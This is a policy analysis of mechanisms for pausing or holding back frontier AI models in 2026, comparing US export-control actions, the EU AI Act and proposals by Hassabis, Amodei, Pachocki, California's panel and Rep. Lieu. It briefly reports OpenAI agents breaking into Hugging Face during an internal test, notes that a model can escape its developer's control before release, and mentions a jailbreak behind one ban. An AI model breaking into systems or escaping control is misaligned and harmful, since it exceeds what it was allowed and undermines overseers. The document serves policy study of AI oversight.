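The table probably leaves out some reviews, since it covers only those that companies or reporters have made public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists the reviews of the Anthropic models, GPT-5.6 and the Gemini model, all of which came before the framework was ready. They therefore show how officials improvised but reveal little about how the framework operates.

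Astra is the clearest case since August. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman called its review productive and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it". His "of course" suggests that a leading developer no longer sees refusal as realistic, though he may have meant only that OpenAI wanted a second opinion on a model with critical cyber capabilities.

#### Keeping other reviewers out

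The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic appears to have complied with the request for Mythos 5.1, while the institute's director has said his staff tested Astra before its release.

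This kind of delay could make a release less safe. If the American review takes most of the time before launch, the British testers, who are among the best-resourced in the world, get less time or none. A company with a fixed launch date would then have fewer people looking for faults.

US officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without those reports, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a review found a fault or merely took up time.

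On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors might supply some of the missing evidence if the companies let them publish it.

### Europe's power to decide

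The European Commission doesn't have to borrow a power from export law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its powers include ordering a company to restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. This is a power to forbid, and the Act sets out how the Commission can get there:

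1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.
3. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
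4. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce the risk or take the model off the market.
5. If the developer disobeys, it can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission orders a restriction, but the Commission can skip this step in an emergency. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic received neither a hearing nor a statement of reasons before it had to switch off Fable 5.

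The Act is less precise about when the Commission may use its strongest power, which is to require a model's withdrawal or recall. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The courts may well read a stricter test into those words, but developers can't be sure of that yet.

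Europe also has no equivalent of the 30-day window. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, but it can sell the model while it waits for an answer, however long the Commission takes. The Commission has a veto but no automatic delay, the reverse of the invented AI safety board's position.

| Question | The June order | The Fable 5 controls | The EU's AI Act |
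|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock? | The developer gives access | No clock: the ban applied at once | No clock before launch |
| What stops it? | The developer can withdraw from the review | Commerce lifts the controls | The Commission accepts binding commitments |
| What if nobody decides? | The model goes to trusted partners | Foreigners stay locked out | The model stays on sale |
| How many renewals are there? | None provided for | No limit | None needed, since a restriction can be permanent |
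| Who can override? | The developer, by releasing anyway | The President or Congress, and possibly a court | The EU's courts |
| Who bears the cost of waiting? | The developer and its customers | Anthropic and users worldwide | Europeans exposed to the risk while the Commission investigates |

The Commission's powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so they have hardly any track record to compare with the American cases. Even a successful order would cover only the EU, and a company could respond by leaving the European market. The American directive affected users everywhere because Anthropic runs its models from the United States.

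### The case for and against improvised holds

The main argument for improvised holds is speed. The Commerce Department stopped all access in an evening. Congress had passed no law for blocking a dangerous model, and waiting for it to pass one would have been reckless if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model and that its action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

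Officials can also loosen an improvised hold quickly. With no set procedure to follow, Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 after two weeks. A formal process might have required it to settle the whole dispute first.

The need for speed justifies acting without giving reasons much better in the first few days than in the next two weeks. An emergency power could let officials act at once but require them to give reasons within, say, five days. The government would lose little from this requirement if its evidence was good. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic would at least have known what it had to fix or dispute.

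The most serious objection is the lack of a stated standard. The industry had no shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak is, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began writing one only after the dispute. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also objects that under the secret framework, outsiders will never learn the reasoning behind a result. Developers then can't learn from one another's failures. As late as 4 November, a Pentagon official was promising that the government would soon list the laws that apply to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

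A hold without a standard is also easy to use against political opponents. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called that move "Orwellian". The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

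There is no public proof that politics decided the Fable 5 case. The government also made OpenAI wait, although it had no comparable quarrel with that company. It gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, but Fable 5 was already on sale when the warning arrived and GPT-5.6 was not. Without a published standard, however, officials who decide fairly have no good way to show it.

Holds on American models may also help foreign rivals. If Kimi K2.7 could do what worried Commerce, the ban removed an American product and left a Chinese one available. Anthropic probably lost few foreign customers permanently over an outage of less than three weeks, but all of its foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without notice. A hospital or bank outside the United States now has a reason to keep a non-American model in reserve, even if that model is somewhat worse.

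Two holds in one month, both on products from prominent companies, are a poor guide to how a settled system would work. Officials knew the whole industry was watching, and both companies had direct access to senior people in the administration. A small developer might wait much longer for a reply, and the press might never report its case.

Neither case involved an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it controlled the servers. Once an open-weight model is public, a directive like the one of 12 June can stop further official downloads but can't recall the copies people already have, so a hold on these models has to come before release.

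## Proposed AI pause powers compared

Between June and November 2026, leaders of three AI companies, a panel of experts in California and a member of Congress all proposed regular procedures for holding back a dangerous model, so that officials wouldn't have to improvise as they did with Fable 5. None was law by early December, so the proposals show what rules their proposers want, but not how companies or officials would behave under them.

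### The proposals and where they stand

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. He based it on Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. According to TechCentral, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

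The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so, and Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. The compulsory stage looks much further off. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for more in June. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of one that fails mandatory tests. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay is milder than the comparison suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it, whereas the framework doesn't make developers get permission before each release. Instead, an agency could step in on four grounds:

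- the developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and outside evaluation;
- the evaluator wasn't qualified or independent;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, ban it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic proposes several versions of this power. In the most cautious one, the agency must ask a court for each remedy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

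In November, Amodei (2026) asked for controls on what happens inside the companies too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but it proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could also block a model's training or internal use. The essay outlines legislation but is not a bill. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the same rule.

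Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that companies agree on capability limits among themselves. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in place i. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

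A lower score means better prediction. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's average uncertainty was about that of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A later model scored about 0.76 (2.1 tokens) and began to solve open problems in mathematics.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He expects new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but this range is a forecast and not his proposed limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). His post doesn't mention any other company agreeing to the proposal. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports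 that Amodei credited OpenAI for the yardstick a week later, though that does not commit him to a limit.

California's panel, which Governor Gavin Newsom set up in the autumn, reported on 18 November. Under its proposal, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A court could review the order, and the state would rescind it once the danger had passed. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, the strictest state bills had made little progress while modest ones became law.

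Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in July that would make companies report incidents to the government. It also calls for a formal response procedure, ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses. A rival draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan might also undercut California, because it would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

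In the table, a dash marks a point that published accounts of the proposal leave open.

| Proposal | Trigger | Clock | Default at expiry | Renewal | Override or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, first stage | The developer submits a model | Up to 30 days | The developer may release | – | The developer can release anyway |
| Hassabis, second stage | Any frontier model for the US market | – | Blocked until it passes | – | – |
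| Anthropic, June | One of four violations | A set period for emergency orders | An emergency order lapses unless a court upholds it | – | Fast-track court review |
| Amodei, November | A much more capable model | 60 to 90 days | The model may help build its successor | An agency can extend | – |
| Pachocki | A model nears an agreed score | None | Blocked until monitoring improves | A new limit after each milestone | – |
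| California panel | A company won't contain a dangerous system | None | Shut down until the danger passes | – | Court review |
| Lieu | An incident or malfunction | – | – | – | – |

Most of the dashes are under renewal and appeal. The proposals cover when a hold should begin in much more detail than what happens when one side wants to extend it and the other doesn't. Pachocki's limits and California's shutdown order have no fixed duration. Both last until someone judges that a condition has been met, which allows the kind of open-ended wait that made the Fable 5 controls so hard to predict.

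### What a hold on release doesn't stop

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a hold on public release couldn't have prevented the break-in. Criminals usually can't misuse a model until its developer releases it or someone steals it, but a model can escape its developer's control, or speed up development of a more dangerous one, before it is released.

Laws tend to control release because it is a transaction that outsiders can see. The bill text in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), dated 22 July, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that uses a model only on its own servers, for its own research, therefore doesn't appear to deploy it.

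A company can also outlast a hold more easily if it can keep using the model internally. The invented company lost $10 million in sales for each day its safety board held a model back. Suppose using the model in its own research is worth another $4 million a day. A 30-day hold on release alone would cost the company $300 million. A hold that also stopped internal use would cost $420 million, so the board could insist on a more expensive repair.

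Hassabis's body would leave this gap open, because models would need its pass only for deployment in the US market. Anthropic's June framework would partly close it by requiring developers to report on the risks of models they use internally if those were substantially riskier than the ones on sale. But the agency's remedies are mostly bans on deployment, and it is unclear whether they would apply to a model used only inside the company.

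Amodei's November outline requires a risk assessment whenever internal use begins and lets regulators block that use. Pachocki's limits would apply earlier, because developers would agree not to train a model past the threshold until they could monitor it. He also wants companies to test their safety arguments before a model's first use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. California's panel would allow limits on using AI to design AI. Its shutdown order could probably apply to an internal system, but only after something had gone wrong and the company had refused to act. Lieu's procedure also starts with an incident.

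Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't audit a company's private delays, so a rule on internal use also needs someone who can check compliance. Amodei would require every frontier company to host embedded evaluators. California's panel would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Disclosure is easier to enforce than a ban, though it alone wouldn't slow anything down.

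### One model, four submissions

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0, immediately starts using it to design the next one, and submits it for release. After 30 days the reviewer finds that the model will help users break into companies' networks. The developer spends a week lightly retraining the model and resubmits it. It does this three times, for a total of four submissions.

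In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer has no need to resubmit. It can release the model on day 30, or earlier, whatever the reviewers think. It might still want their approval, since Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". In the second stage, when a model needs a pass, the case runs as follows:

1. On day 30 the model fails, and the developer can't deploy it in the United States.
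2. The developer resubmits on days 37, 74 and 111, and the last review ends on day 141.
3. If each review has an independent 80 percent chance of catching the flaw, the model has about a 59 percent chance of passing at least one of the four. A body that keeps its file and checks the old fault first should do much better.
4. The developer uses the model in its research for all 141 days and breaks no rule.

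The fourth step may matter more than the third. If the company normally produces a new model every three months, it will have a successor before the last review ends, partly because the held model helped build it. It may then drop the held model and submit the new one, which would leave the reviewers with a more capable system to deal with even though they had prevailed in every review.

Amodei's November outline combines a block on release with the research wait. With a 90-day wait, the same case looks different:

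1. On day 0 the wait starts. The developer can use the model for safety work but not to improve future models.
2. On day 30 the regulator blocks the release.
3. On day 37 the developer has a lightly changed version. If the law compares it with the last model that completed a wait, the new version is still much more capable and must wait until day 127. If the law compares it with the version before, it is hardly more capable at all and needs no wait, so the developer can use it for research immediately.
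4. On day 90 the original model's wait ends. It may now help to build its successor, although two versions have failed their release reviews and a third is under review.

The waiting period prevents internal use for three months at most, unless the agency extends it or uses its separate power to block internal use. A sensible law would link the release review to the decision on internal use, so that a model that failed the review over loss of control can't begin research work by default when the wait ends.

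The third step shows how much depends on the words "much more capable". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. A developer that releases this often could split one large improvement across several models, none of which would start a wait if each were compared only with the one before. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. Perplexity would be a poor measure for this comparison because, as Exame notes, training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity score.

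### Defaults and clocks

If a model stays blocked until a reviewer approves it, the developer can't get it released by waiting. But the reviewer has little reason to hurry, as when the gain-of-function policy arrived ten months late while researchers waited. The reviewer may also use the delay to extract promises unrelated to the model. If the model is instead released by default when the review period ends, the reviewer has to hurry, and a developer can exploit the deadline by submitting several models in the week before Christmas.

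The better default depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so release by default may be tolerable for many such models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it should stay blocked until somebody decides. In September, Amodei suggested a similar principle for the most capable systems. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that a model past a set threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go on sale. That would put the burden of proof on the party that wants to proceed, in this case the developer, which NASA's managers failed to do before the Challenger launch.

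If the review clock starts only when the reviewer has full information, a developer can't hold back its worst test results until just before the deadline. But the reviewer can postpone the deadline indefinitely by asking for one more document. It would help to publish a list of what the developer must supply, and to start the clock after five working days unless the reviewer has named something missing from the list. Anthropic's framework instead makes it a violation to give the evaluator too little time or access, so the developer has a reason to cooperate early and nobody has to stop a clock. But an evaluator who always asks for more could keep a company permanently in violation, so the agency would have to judge how much access was enough.

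Allowing renewal only on new evidence prevents a reviewer from extending a hold merely to wear the developer down. It fits the earlier calculation, in which a second month of testing was not worth the delay after the first had found nothing. But it also encourages a reviewer to save a finding from the first week to justify a renewal in the fourth, and a developer to steer evaluators away from the tests most likely to find something. The law could require reviewers to report findings within a few days, and treat a refusal of access as grounds for renewal. Amodei's waiting period needs the new-evidence rule more than most proposals do, because an agency that could extend the wait whenever it liked would have open-ended control over a company's research.

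### Resubmission and referral

A record of past reviews that follows a resubmitted model makes it much harder for the model to pass by luck, and would probably do more than a fee for each attempt, like the one the patent office charges. But a mistaken first refusal can prejudice every later review, and a developer that has repaired a fault may not get credit for it. A developer whose model has a bad record also has a reason to rename the model or change it just enough to call it new, so the record should attach to the underlying weights and everything derived from them.

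Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. California's panel also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators. Random assignment stops shopping, but if each resubmission goes to a new evaluator who hasn't seen the old file, the reviews become nearly independent, and a persistent developer gets a fresh chance of approval each time.

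Anthropic's proposal would require a new report when a developer deploys a model that is "materially more capable" than any it has deployed before, or that has materially weaker safeguards. A developer could also get a limited version approved and then improve it in steps that are each too small to require a new report. The change might show up in the six-monthly risk reports, but perhaps months later.

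Automatic referral sends a dispute to a decider before the deadline, so nobody can bury it as managers buried the O-ring warning, and silence can't settle it. The risk is that reviewers refer every difficult case to avoid blame, and the decider, with little time or expertise, approves their recommendation or the company's without much thought. The choice of decider also matters, because a president can act quickly but may have political reasons to favour one company, while a court is more independent but much slower.

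Anthropic's proposed emergency order is the most carefully designed referral among the proposals. The agency could act at once against an imminent catastrophic risk, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would therefore have to bring its evidence to someone else promptly, which Commerce never had to do over Fable 5. The right length for the period is hard to set. If courts typically needed six weeks and the order lasted four, a developer could get its model back by filing long briefs. The law could let a judge extend the order briefly while deciding, provided the agency had filed its evidence on time.

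### Reasons and signatures

Published reasons let other developers learn from a refusal and let outsiders see whether a reviewer treats companies alike. They may also help developers game the review and attackers find flaws, as a published hacking test might. Reviewers who expect publication may write bland reasons that nobody can challenge. Anthropic would let outside evaluators publish their concerns, including complaints about how the developer treated them. Developers could remove trade secrets and dangerous details from public reports if they said what kind of material they had removed. A reviewer could similarly publish the result and the standard immediately, but hold back the details until the developer had fixed the flaw.

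Larry Mulloy waived his own constraint on shuttle launches six times without the programme manager knowing. A rule requiring a signed explanation for every override would have made that much harder. Executives would most likely abuse the rule by pressing the reviewer to withdraw a hold, so that they have nothing to sign and the record shows agreement. The rule should therefore also cover withdrawn holds, with the reviewer explaining what changed. Lawyers may still reduce the explanations to boilerplate. Anthropic proposes that each developer name the officer accountable for its safety framework and certify every year that it has complied. That is a useful start, but a yearly certificate would provide little information about any single decision.

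### Objections and replies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. Hassabis's and Anthropic's proposals both exempt small developers. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a company is covered only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would have no duties, however large its models.

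The exemption addresses the complaint about cost, but not the one about who writes the rules. Hassabis's body would get its money from the companies it tested. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told reporters that a process limited to the companies mainly "solves the companies' problems". The exemption also creates a risk, because a small firm can build a dangerous model if training becomes cheap enough. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests adding a capability threshold later.

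Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the power to pause AI. The June proposals address this. They confine the power to four kinds of risk, bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of a model, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a fast appeal. But Anthropic presents most of these safeguards as options for legislators to choose from, so a legislature could adopt the power without them.

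A new procedure would leave export controls in place. TechCentral points out that a determined administration could still use them, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls them "a standing policy tool". A company that had passed every test could face a second hold from a different department. Congress could reduce this risk by making the new procedure the only lawful way to keep a model from American users on safety grounds.

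Foreign competition is the objection most likely to stop a law from passing. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how he would protect that lead, with tighter controls on chips, stronger defences against the theft of models and measures against copying a model by training on its answers. Hassabis would apply his tests to models from any country, but he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. It could perhaps keep their products off the US market, but it couldn't stop them from releasing open weights online.

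During a 90-day wait, as during Anthropic's 14-day one, a company would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. If each new model made researchers 20 percent faster, each wait would set them back about 15 days. If a company produced a new model every 90 days, no model could help build its immediate successor. Amodei might well see that as the purpose of the rule, but a rival not bound by it would gain more from each new model.

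Others think the wait is far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which AI needs six more generations of self-improvement to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic's 14-day wait per generation would add 84 days in total, while the 90-day legal wait would add up to 540. That is a serious amount of time for safety research, though Häggström wants developers to stop rather than slow down. The two criticisms could each be right in different circumstances, because a 90-day wait could be too long for a country that observes it alone but too short if all countries observe it.

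All of the testing proposals also assume that there are enough qualified evaluators. Anthropic concedes that there aren't yet. It would give developers six months after a law passed to engage an outside evaluator, and it wants public or pooled funding for evaluators, licences and eventually government testers. Funding alone won't make evaluators independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to keep getting work. For that reason, California's panel wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

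Even a well-staffed reviewer may get documents written to satisfy it. The blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write a requirement companies can't game, and notes that Anthropic has produced one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. Evaluators inside the company could compare the two if they had full access, which companies have so far been reluctant to give.
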